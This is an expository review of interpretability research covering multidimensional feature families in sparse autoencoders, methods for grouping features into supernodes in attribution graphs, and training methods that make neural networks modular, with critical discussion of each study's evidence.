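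In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found much smaller families and tested whether models use them. They looked for features that need more than one dimension. Latitude and longitude together don't count if they vary independently, because we could describe each separately. A set of properties that never occur together, such as dog breeds, also splits into simpler features. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the coordinates can split it in either way.

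A circle is a good example. Two dictionary directions are enough to span its plane, but the SAE would have to use both for most points. The penalty on active features makes it cheaper to learn many directions, each for one part of the circle. Neighbouring parts then have similar directions, which makes it possible to find the family:

1. Treat the dictionary directions as nodes in a graph, with cosine similarities as edge weights.
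2. Remove the edges below a threshold, and treat each connected set of directions as a cluster. Engels and colleagues also used spectral clustering.
3. Rebuild the model's activations using only the features in one cluster.
4. Plot the results along pairs of principal components, and look for shapes that don't split into simpler features.

In GPT-2, this produced circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each with its items in the right order. In Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, it produced circles for days and months.

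Engels and colleagues also scored 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by how hard they are to split. Days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The score uses no information about calendars, so these ranks are useful support. But months fell to 105th when the score's two measures were combined in another way. Engels and colleagues aren't sure why they found so few other families they could interpret. Some may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may miss some, or there may not be many.

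They tested the circles with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. When they moved the representation of "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average, the model's answer shifted to match the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation.

The plane found by clustering SAE features also worked. After the intervention at layer 8, the original answer scored an average of 2.01 points below the new one, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the questions. The same plane worked at layer 6 too, where the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect. This is much stronger evidence for a family than agreement between two clusterings, because moving along the family changes the model's answers.

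GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days. A model can therefore have an orderly family of features without being able to do the task those features seem suited to.

### Seven points or one ring?

Engels and colleagues also reported that the circle of days may represent time continuously. In Mistral 7B, adding "very early" to a day moved its representation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts but think the model instead has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

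In Llama 3.1 8B, stating a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents the time of day mostly outside that plane.

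Sentences that left the day uncertain didn't fill the gaps between days either. When a sentence made Monday and Tuesday equally likely for an event, the representation moved closer to the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days. In ordinary web text, representations of the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, seven distinct clusters remained.

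They also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's later activations changed little near each day and quickly between days, as one would expect from seven states. This result is somewhat less certain, because changes in the scores for the day names account for part of the pattern. Days are also discrete, so colours or temperatures might behave differently.

The features for the seven days of the week belong together and have a real order. But the model doesn't seem to use values between the days, which a continuous scale would include.

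### One curve cut into many features

When a concept varies continuously, an SAE can represent it in several ways. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study this for manifolds (curved structures with few dimensions) in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* An SAE can use a small set of features as coordinates for the whole manifold, which they call compact capture. Or it can tile the manifold with features that each respond to one part of it.

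Cosine similarity and co-activation, measured by phi, can both fail to group features that lie on a circle. Suppose seven feature directions are evenly spaced around one. Neighbours are about 51 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.62, but features three steps apart have a cosine of −0.90. A method that follows chains of similar neighbours can find the whole circle, while one that requires every pair to be similar can't. If each input lies at one point on the circle, only one or two neighbouring features are active at a time. Features further apart are never active together, so their phi is negative even though they belong to the same circle.

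Clustering by direction may do even worse with compact capture. Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an idealised SAE captures a curve with a fixed set of k features. One condition is that no two dictionary directions have a cosine similarity above 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a curve in a plane. The theorem therefore applies when the directions are too different for cosine similarity to group them.

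Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial data made from known shapes in 128 dimensions, using an SAE with 512 features. The SAE captured the shapes best when it used about four features per input. With fewer, the curves were split across unrelated groups of features, and with more, many redundant features were active at each point. In SAEs trained on real language models, the researchers found a mixture of shared and local features, which they call dilution.

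*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's summary of its own research, gives temperature as an example. One feature, labeled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the curve, and another, for extreme heat, at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the features are parts of one scale.

To recover such families, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets, to the pattern of active and inactive features. The model estimates a coupling for each pair of features, which measures how strongly one feature's presence raises or lowers the chance of the other after accounting for the remaining features. Strong couplings, whether positive or negative, count as evidence for a family. In the artificial data, the groups found this way matched the true shapes. Goodfire reports that the method also found curved structures in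 Llama 3.1 8B without any labels, though it gives examples and no success rate. Its researchers don't think sorting SAE features after training is the most efficient approach, and they are working on tools that look for curves directly.

### What superposition leaves unexplained

Superposition alone doesn't require related features to have any particular arrangement. Mendel argues in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) that the superposition hypothesis therefore leaves out something important.

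Suppose we had a perfect list of a layer's features, with a description of each and of when it is active. If superposition explained everything that matters, we could assign the features new, nearly perpendicular directions and get an equally useful layer, perhaps after allowing for which features tend to occur together. Mendel thinks the new layer would contain less information that the model could use than the original. Copying the original directions would fix this, but we would then have a huge table of numbers and no explanation of why the features have those directions.

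The main evidence is that the features for the days of the week form a circle in calendar order. This order is harder to explain than high similarity between the features, which we would expect because the days occur in similar contexts. Seven points can go around a circle in 360 orders, if we ignore rotations and reflections, and only one is the calendar order.

Mendel also cites feature splitting and the rich patterns in UMAP plots as evidence. UMAP plots are two-dimensional maps designed to keep similar features close together. They are weaker evidence because they don't always show such patterns. For example, Kendiukhov's UMAP plots of Geneformer's features had no visible structure.

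Mendel considers three ways to explain how features are arranged. Each arrangement may need its own explanation, a general theory of arrangement may extend the theory of superposition, or a new theory may replace superposition theory. One candidate for an extension is a tree in which general features branch into specific ones, but a tree can't easily explain features arranged in a circle.

The families themselves may also be a side effect of people writing many similar sentences. In a space where the distance between two sentences matches the difference in their meaning, a sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about boats and sentences about other blue things. Similar sentences would form clusters even if the space had no separate parts for boats or for blue. If SAE training works somewhat like clustering, it could find features in such a space too. Feature families may still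 be useful, but finding them isn't enough to establish that the model computes with them.

### The text, the dictionary and the network

Families may largely mirror topics in the text. Li and colleagues found their lobes by counting features in the Pile, and they labelled them using the Pile's document types. The lobes also match the features' directions, which the researchers didn't use to form them. That match could still reflect topics, because the SAE learned the directions from the model's activations on text.

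Another reply is that a language model should represent the topics of its training data, so families that reflect those topics may be exactly what it learned. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that correlations in the training data can produce circular arrangements. Such an arrangement can still be part of how the model works, but Feucht and colleagues (2026), whom they also cite, found that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle for the calculation. Only an intervention on the family can settle whether the model uses it.

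Families may also depend on how researchers train the SAE. A larger dictionary splits features more finely, and a different random start can produce different features. Bhalla and colleagues reply that this instability is natural when concepts lie on curves, since many different sets of features can cover the same curve equally well. The features would then change between runs while the family stayed the same.

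This reply is plausible. One could test it by training SAEs of different sizes from different random starts, grouping the features of each, and comparing the subspaces the groups span. Comparing the number of groups would be much less informative. Kendiukhov found an average of 7.8 clusters per layer in Geneformer and 6.3 in scGPT, another model of cells, whose dictionaries were less than half as large. Kendiukhov infers that the number depends more on biology than on the model. But the analysis used the same resolution setting for both models, which may partly explain why the numbers are similar.

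The type of SAE could also matter. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues used an older design that limits activity with a penalty, and they leave open whether the groups they found would appear with newer designs.

An especially useful control would be to randomise the language model's weights, train an SAE on its activations for the same text, and repeat the clustering. Li and colleagues' baselines shuffle the labels or replace the feature directions, but they keep the same language model. A lobe for code might also appear in the random network, because code and English use different tokens. The circle of days should be harder to reproduce, because nothing obvious in a random network would put the days in calendar order.

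## Can groups of features replace single features in a circuit?

Features in a family resemble each other, but simplifying a circuit diagram requires groups of features that play the same role in a computation. Suppose two features are both active on the word "Texas", but one raises the model's score for "Austin" and the other its score for "Houston". Someone reading the text that activates them would label both "Texas", so a family based on meaning would include both. Merging them into one node would hide the difference between recalling the state's capital and recalling its largest city.

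### Grouping features by hand

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues have four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = a_s × w,

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The method keeps the attention patterns fixed, so that the effects simply add up and each feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. The graph therefore shows what information moves between tokens, but not why the attention heads moved it.

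A researcher then merges features into supernodes, which become the boxes in the finished diagram. For example, a small model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. On this prompt, only the word's initial D matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merge them into one supernode.

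They have no fixed rule for grouping features into supernodes. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, they group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically by their directions or by the graph's edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

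This flexibility makes the diagrams readable, but a supernode then partly reflects the question the researcher is asking. One "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on the basketball player's name. Including it makes sense for a prompt about Jordan but would be wrong for one about company mergers.

### What the finished diagram leaves out

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) gives counts before and after grouping for the Dallas question in Gemma 2 2B, where the graph had 1,182 features. The table compares a published manual grouping with the paper's automatic one.

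| Grouping | Features kept | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Replacement is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that flows through the grouped features. Completeness is the share of the input to the diagram's nodes that comes from grouped features, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more.

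The handmade diagram uses only 21 features, less than 2% of the total, yet accounts for 30% of the influence. The remaining 70% takes other routes, so the diagram describes one important path rather than the whole computation. Even with 458 features, almost half the influence is missing. These losses come from leaving features out, and neither score measures the further loss from treating different features in a supernode as the same.

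### Testing a group by changing it

Ameisen and colleagues tested each supernode by setting all its features to the negative of their normal values and measuring how the other supernodes and the output changed. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group strongly affected the score for "basketball" but had less effect on the other group. This supports their claim that the two groups contribute through parallel paths.

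In the problem 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the path that computes the last digit, but left the path for the sum's rough size mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then give 92, from adding 6 to itself, but the model answered 91. The evidence that the two paths are separate is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact account of how the model obtains each digit.

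These tests change all the members of a group together, so they show that the group matters but not that its members are interchangeable. To test whether they are, one could raise some members and lower others while keeping the group's total activity the same. If the group can replace its members, the output should barely change.

Birardi and Paulo use a more demanding test, which tries to replace one of the model's answers with another. Their method groups features by their activity on four or five short prompts related to the original question. For example, a feature that is always most active just before the word "capital" goes into a group called "Say (capital)". The test suppresses the groups for one state and amplifies those for another, and it succeeds if the model names the second state's capital.

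With Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the handmade groups for 38. Random features from the same layers never succeeded. Features chosen only by their influence on the output succeeded for at most six states, even when about 100 were used together. Handmade and automatic groups were compared only for Texas, because the groups for the other states were always automatic.

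The next table shows the success rates on four kinds of question, including all pairs of states.

| Question | Pairs tested | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

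For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked. They also made several attempts with random features, so the repeated attempts don't explain the gap. But some combinations include features that directly promote the new answer, and amplifying "Say (Austin)" should produce "Austin" even if the rest of the grouping is wrong. Results for the intermediate group alone, such as "Texas", are better evidence about the steps of the computation.

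The random controls also show why lowering the original answer's score is a weak test. In three of the four kinds of question, random features lowered that score more than the labelled groups did, but they seldom led to the intended new answer.

### Grouping by causes and effects

Arora and colleagues group MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by what drives them and what they do to the output. For each neuron and prompt, they estimate how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to the score of each likely output. They then compare two neurons by the cosine similarity a of their input profiles and the cosine similarity b of their output profiles. After setting negative values to zero, they combine the two with a harmonic mean,

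s = 2ab / (a + b),

and average s over the prompts on which both neurons appear.

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5, but s is only 0.18. The method would therefore tend to separate the two "Texas" features in the first example.

Spectral clustering on these scores produced 64 groups for a set of questions about state capitals. Almost none of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output, compared with 10.3% when k-means clustered the same profiles. However, the groups were not well separated, with a silhouette score of only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. Arora and colleagues also chose the number of groups by hand.

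Ablations on the Dallas question gave sensible results. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group for the first token of a capital's name made the model answer with the state instead, giving "Texas" a probability of 93.4%. Switching off a group that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Switching off most of the other groups individually had little effect, perhaps because other groups have similar effects or because these groups matter more on other questions.

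### Grouping by description

The automatic method of Patel and colleagues uses descriptions of features to group them. A language model, GPT-5 mini, writes each description from five pieces of text that activate the feature and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The model then forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups.

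In one test, a separate language model call receives a group's description and has to pick which of ten features belongs to the group. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for automatic groups made from the top 50 features, compared with 66.6% for groups made by hand and 22.1% for random groups. This comparison favours the automatic method, because that method formed its groups from the same kind of description that the test uses. When the test instead used text that activates the features, the results were almost equal, at 81.7% for the automatic groups and 81.8% for those made by hand.

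In 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the method also found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas" in the Dallas question. Switching these groups off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activity raised it. Together, these results are stronger evidence of the groups' role than the drop alone.

On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure of the computation. The method ignores each feature's layer, position in the prompt and edges, so it may give the same label, "numbers", to features that compute the last digit and features that estimate the size of the sum.

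### Compression by optimal transport

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares features by the tokens where they are most active. It represents each feature by its 500 strongest activations in a large body of text, giving more weight to stronger ones. Each of these tokens becomes a point z, which joins the model's activations from every layer at that token. Because z includes every layer, features from different layers share a common space.

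The distance between features u and v is the least work needed to turn one weighted set of points into the other:

D(u, v) = min Σ π_pq ‖z_p − z_q‖.

Here π_pq is the amount of weight moved from point p to point q, and the minimum is over all ways of moving the weight. For example, if each feature has all its weight at a single point, D is the distance between those two points.

The stated goal is to divide the circuit into a fixed number of supernodes C that minimise

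Σ_C [1 / (|C|(|C| − 1))] Σ_{u≠v in C} D(u, v),

where |C| is the number of features in the supernode. This adds up the average distance within each supernode. Taken literally, and counting single features as zero, it can favour one huge group. Five groups with an average distance of 0.3 would score 1.5, while four single features and one large group with an average distance of 1 would score only 1. In practice, Cao and colleagues use agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges nearby groups and doesn't minimise this sum directly.

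They compressed circuits from 50 features to 5 supernodes and from 200 features to 20 supernodes. The circuit for the Dallas question went from 50 features to 7 supernodes. To evaluate the groups, a language model described half of a sample of features from each supernode, then tried to distinguish the other half from features outside the supernode. Its average accuracy over 200 circuits was as follows:

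| Grouping method | Gemma 2 2B, 50 to 5 | Gemma 2 2B, 200 to 20 | GPT-2, 50 to 5 | GPT-2, 200 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 0.605 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 0.737 |
| Similar directions | 0.519 | 0.552 | 0.690 | 0.718 |
| Language model | 0.582 | – | 0.654 | – |

The samples contain equal numbers of members and outsiders, so guessing would score about 0.5. Optimal transport is clearly better than comparing directions in Gemma, and about as good or slightly better in GPT-2. But 0.6 is a modest score for groups that are supposed to have an obvious shared meaning.

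Cao and colleagues don't report how much of the model's behaviour the compressed circuits keep, so the tenfold reduction in nodes doesn't show that the explanation is ten times simpler. The distance also ignores how features affect the output. Two features that are active at the same places with the same relative strengths have a distance of zero, even if one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. The method finds feature families within a circuit, but these may not be the groups needed to explain the circuit.

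### Starting from behaviours

Researchers can also group a model's predictions first, then look for the parts of the model behind each group. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues grouped predictions by the gradient of the error on each one. If two predictions have similar gradients, the same small change in the weights improves both, so they may depend on the same skill. A researcher still has to find the mechanism that the predictions in a group share.

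Marks and colleagues applied this approach to sparse feature circuits in 2024. They used SAE features as nodes and chose which features and edges to keep by estimating their causal effects. By tracing a circuit for a group of similar predictions, they could study behaviours that no researcher had specified in advance, such as continuing a numbered sequence.

Cao and colleagues built on this work by looking for feature groups that recur across circuits. They used k-means to sort about 18,000 confident, correct predictions into 500 clusters, based on the model's activations instead of gradients. For a few interesting clusters, they traced a 200-feature circuit for each prediction and compressed it to 10 supernodes. They then grouped features that often shared a supernode.

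For numbered sequences, this produced one group that detects an opening bracket and another that continues earlier patterns. A feature in the second group responds to an earlier "02" when "03" comes next. Other examples include groups for HTML tag names and for apostrophes.

These groups are plausible, but their recurrence across prompts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the distance between two features is the same for every prompt. Features that are close will usually share a supernode whenever both appear in a circuit. The recurrence does show that the same features matter on several similar prompts, but ablating them on new prompts would better test whether they also have the same function each time.

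### From one prompt to many

Many supernodes are specific to a prompt by design. Patel and colleagues tell the language model to decide how finely to group features based on the prompt. On the Dallas question, it may put the states around Texas into one group and keep Texas separate. On a question about Atlanta, Georgia would need its own group and Texas could be grouped with other states. Combining such diagrams would therefore not give a single division of the model's features.

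Arora and colleagues come closer by clustering neurons over a whole set of questions. But two neurons that never appear in the same circuit get a similarity of zero, even if they do the same job on different inputs, such as mapping Dallas to Texas and Atlanta to Georgia. The method might still group them through other neurons that are similar to both.

The swaps between states are the most direct evidence that groups carry over from one question to another. Features found on the Dallas question can lead the model to answer "Austin" on a question about another state's city. But these questions have the same form, and all four kinds of question in the experiment require two steps of factual recall, so the results don't show that the groups would work in a conversation or a computer program.

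A description of the whole model also needs connections that hold across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a fixed weight V between two features from the directions that one writes and the other reads. Unfortunately, so many features share the residual stream that V can be large even for features that are never active together. They reduce this interference by using

V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t],

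where a_s and a_t are the activations of the earlier and later features, and E is the average over many texts. If the features are never active together, the result is zero.

For a feature that promotes the names of games, this correction made many more of the strongest connections understandable. But it also makes some extremely small weights look important, so it does more than remove interference from the graph. It leaves out connections through attention and handles suppression poorly, since a feature is rarely active at the same time as one it switches off. Clusters of the resulting graph would therefore miss some relationships needed to describe the whole model.

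## Can networks be trained to be modular, and are they then easier to understand?

Standard training scores a network only on its outputs, so it doesn't directly favour a modular solution over a thoroughly mixed one that gives equally good answers. Researchers have therefore looked for pressures that do favour modules, partly to explain why brains have them and partly to add the same pressures to training.

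### Why modules might arise at all

Clune, Mouret and Lipson proposed in 2013 that modules evolve because every connection carries a penalty, so a link between two parts that depend little on each other isn't worth keeping. Pruning imitates this pressure, which is why Filan and colleagues used it. Their results only partly support the idea, since pruning made perceptrons more modular relative to copies with shuffled weights but didn't do the same for small convolutional networks.

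Changing goals could also favour modules if the goals share sub-problems. Suppose a network has to add two handwritten digits and later multiply them. If separate parts of the network read the digits, only the part that combines them has to change. Ordinary training has one fixed goal, so it lacks this pressure.

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) tested whether modules also help networks handle unfamiliar inputs. They built a network in which two inputs pass through separate blocks before meeting, and trained it on a bell-shaped function of both inputs, using data from only two opposite quadrants. The network was usually just as accurate in the other two quadrants, because each block had learned its own part of the function. A fully connected network did much worse there. In two or three of 20 runs,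 however, the modular network learned a different solution that worked only in the training quadrants. This is good evidence that modules can help with unfamiliar inputs, but the researchers built the modules in, so it isn't evidence that changing conditions create them.

The same study has much more direct evidence for a third cause, noise that grows with a neuron's activity, roughly as it does in real neurons. Qian and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each from its own input. During training they added random noise to each neuron's activation h, with variance σ²|h|^α. When α was 0, the noise was equally strong everywhere, and the networks solved the task with thoroughly mixed wiring. When α was 1 (Poisson-like noise) or 2, the neurons formed four clusters, one for each function.

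For one hidden layer, the noise adds an average error of

ΔL = σ² Σ W_ij² |h_j|^α,

where W_ij is the weight from hidden neuron j to output i. If α is 0, this is just the L2 penalty on those weights. Rotating the hidden activations doesn't change that penalty, so mixing the four functions costs nothing. If α is larger, the cost depends on how active each neuron is. The nonlinearity matters too, since a linear network stayed mixed even with α = 2. Qian and colleagues could derive the effect exactly only in special cases, so the evidence for deep nonlinear networks comes from experiments.

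They then removed the noise and added the sum of W_ij²|h_j|^α over all layers to the training loss, which also produced modules. Dropout, which acts like noise with variance proportional to h², produced them too. That may be another reason dropout made Filan and colleagues' perceptrons more clusterable, besides the duplicated neurons that Lange and colleagues found.

Stronger noise makes the clusters clearer but increases the error on new data. Even with the noise-free penalty, the amount of training data needed grows exponentially with the number of separate functions. To learn that an output ignores the other inputs, the network needs examples that lie close together but differ in those inputs. Qian and colleagues estimate that D functions need about D·m^D examples, where m is the number needed along one dimension. If m were 5, four functions would need 2,500 examples and ten would need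 about 98 million.

The task is also an ideal case, because the four functions share nothing. Even so, the networks without activity-dependent noise solved it without separating the functions, so finding no modules in a trained network doesn't mean that its task has no separate parts.

### Rewarding low n-cuts

Filan and colleagues tried to produce clusters by penalising the eigenvalues used in spectral clustering. If the kth smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian is close to zero, the graph can be divided into k clusters with little weight between them. These eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights. For a symmetric form of the Laplacian, the derivative of an eigenvalue with respect to the matrix is uuᵀ, where u is its unit eigenvector. Ordinary gradient training can therefore reduce the eigenvalues.

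They penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues in perceptrons with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They kept the networks this small because computing eigenvalues was slow, which they later traced largely to a coding problem. Each row below gives the average over ten networks.

| Training | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
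|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Plain, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes networks more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, with little loss of accuracy. The absolute n-cut fell both with and without pruning, but without pruning the n-cut of the shuffles fell even further, so the trained networks were left less clusterable than their own shuffles. The penalty seems to have changed the sizes of the weights so much that almost any arrangement of them would be easier to cut.

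With pruning, the penalty more than doubled the gap between trained and shuffled networks, from 0.32 to 0.80. The share of weight crossing cluster boundaries fell from about 59% to 46%. But the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, a considerable increase for such an easy task. The test may understate what the penalty can do, since the penalty encourages a division into at most four clusters, while the n-cut in the table is for 12.

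Their other method changes only the starting weights. It randomly gives each hidden neuron one of c tags, then multiplies weights between neurons with different tags by β and weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1). With ten tags and β = 0.6, same-tag weights become 4.6 times as large, while the average size of all the weights stays the same.

This method made perceptrons more clusterable, especially with pruning, and didn't reduce their test accuracy. It had much less effect on convolutional networks, for which the researchers used a milder β of 0.8. Some of the clusters may be left over from the starting weights. For both methods, Filan and colleagues measured how the weights were arranged but not whether any cluster performed a distinct function.

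### Separate clusters without separate jobs

Golechha and colleagues did test this. They added their measure C, the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters, to the training loss:

L = L_CE − λ Σ C.

L_CE is the usual prediction error, the sum runs over the chosen weight matrices, and λ was 40. The paper also writes this formula with a plus sign, which would penalise clusterability if the added term were C itself. Before training, the researchers divided each matrix's inputs and outputs into four equal blocks in numerical order. A clustering algorithm gave slightly better starting points, but the advantage disappeared during training.

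The method can separate clusters almost completely. A one-layer transformer solved modular addition perfectly even though every component was fully clusterable. Golechha and colleagues also trained image classifiers and fine-tuned GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. They conclude that performance didn't suffer overall, but the modular version of Gemma did worse than the ordinary one on chemistry questions.

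Training for modularity made circuits smaller, at least in the image classifiers. For each CIFAR-10 class, automated pruning removed every connection that didn't contribute to recognising that class. The circuits that remained were on average 61% larger in ordinary networks than in modular ones. Connections removed by the modularity loss don't fully explain this difference, since the loss acted on only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters.

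However, the clusters in the modular networks were no more specialised than groups of neurons in the ordinary ones. In the modular CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but arbitrary blocks of neurons in the ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. In Gemma, neither the modular nor the ordinary version had clusters that specialised in categories of chemistry problem.

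GPT-2 was a partial exception. In the ordinary model, three or four clusters could often each predict the same token alone, while in the modular model usually only one or two could. This might mean that the clusters had specialized. But for about 80% of the samples, no single cluster in the modular model could predict the token correctly, so each cluster may just have become worse at predicting alone.

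These results weaken the case that separate clusters are meaningful. The measure C limits where large weights can go but contains no information about tasks. A network could satisfy it by putting a little of every task in each cluster, like four small networks that vote on the answer. Each cluster would be easy to study alone, but it would not be an identifiable part of the computation.

Golechha and colleagues also argue that searching for features should be easier in modular layers. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so four small blocks have far fewer such directions than one large layer. This argument holds if each feature stays within one block. But a feature could involve neurons in several blocks, and the layer's activations still have as many dimensions as before.

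### Making groups of neurons compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divide the inputs among groups of neurons instead of separating the weights. For each image, only the group with the strongest total response stays active, and the method sets the rest of that layer to zero. The training loss is

L = L_task + α [average H(q) − H(average q)],

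where q is the distribution of responses over the groups for one image and H is entropy, which is high when a distribution is spread out. The first term in the brackets rewards a clear winner for each image. The second rewards an even use of all groups, because otherwise one group could win every time. The class labels enter only through L_task.

They compared this with ordinary training and with Golechha and colleagues' loss, using 100 classes of ImageNet photographs and a layer of 512 neurons split into four groups. They measured the mutual information between an image's class and its most active group, which is at most 1.39 with four groups. They also removed each group and compared the drop in accuracy on the classes that mainly used it with the drop on other classes. The last two columns give the difference between these drops, in percentage points.

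| Training | Accuracy | Class information, second layer | Ablation gap, second layer | Ablation gap, third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.7% | 0.049 | 21.9 | 13.9 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.649 | 11.0 | 18.2 |

Competition raised the mutual information 18-fold and reduced accuracy by only one point. Classes of the same general kind, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. When the researchers trained new networks with more groups, the new groups tended to be subdivisions of the earlier ones.

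The ablations are less impressive. In the second layer, removing a group was barely more selective than in an ordinary network, so a group can respond most strongly to a class without being especially important for classifying it. Mutual information also favours this method, because the method's training loss directly encourages matching inputs with particular groups. The ablation gap in the third layer supports the claim of specialisation much better, but removing a group there still lowered accuracy on other classes by 9.2 points, so the groups were not independent.

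The clusterability loss had the largest gap in the second layer, showing more specialisation than Golechha and colleagues found. But most classes depended on only some of its groups. Because class ownership was uneven, the effective number of groups was about 2.5 in the second layer and 1.7 in the third, rather than four.

The groups could work alone only if they were trained with just the winning group active. When all groups stayed active during training, they still specialized in different classes, but accuracy fell sharply if only the winner was active during testing. Most of the experiments divide a single layer, so it isn't yet clear whether competition can produce modules that span a whole network.

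### Checking modules against a known answer

It is convenient to test whether modules specialise in classes such as dogs and vehicles, but a network may divide its work differently. A stricter test is to train the network on a task whose steps are known in advance and check how well its modules match those steps. This is especially useful for methods that give neurons positions in space, because a tidy layout may look more meaningful than it is.

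Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in 2023, assigns positions to neurons and favours short connections between them. The aim is to make the network's organisation visible in its layout. The method also swaps neurons to find a better order. According to Golechha and colleagues, this takes a number of steps proportional to n·k·L, where n is the number of neurons feeding into a layer, k is the number being sorted and L is the number of layers. Because this requires a lot of computation, the swaps happen only occasionally during training.

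In *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) train each neuron's position, given by three coordinates. Two neurons in adjacent layers connect only if the distance d between them is less than a fixed radius R. The method multiplies the weight of an active connection by a factor that falls smoothly as d² approaches R². If a stronger connection would reduce the prediction error, training moves the two neurons closer, and otherwise it moves them apart. The method adds no separate penalty for long connections.

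They trained the networks on artificial functions. One was a tree in which four functions each combine two of eight inputs, two more combine those results, and a last one combines the remaining two values. The networks saw only inputs and outputs. Zhou and colleagues then extracted a graph of modules in three steps:

1. Cluster the neurons by position, ignoring any that are not on an active path from input to output.
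2. Connect two clusters if more than half of the possible connections between them are active.
3. Match clusters to the known intermediate values by testing which values a simple linear readout can predict from each cluster.

They scored the result by its edge F1, which combines the share of proposed edges that are correct with the share of true edges found. If both shares are one half, F1 is 0.5. Across four kinds of function, F1 was on average more than three times as high as for untrained or randomised networks. It averaged 0.473 for edges that start at an intermediate value rather than an input. Missing edges were more common than false ones, partly because some intermediate values had no matching cluster.

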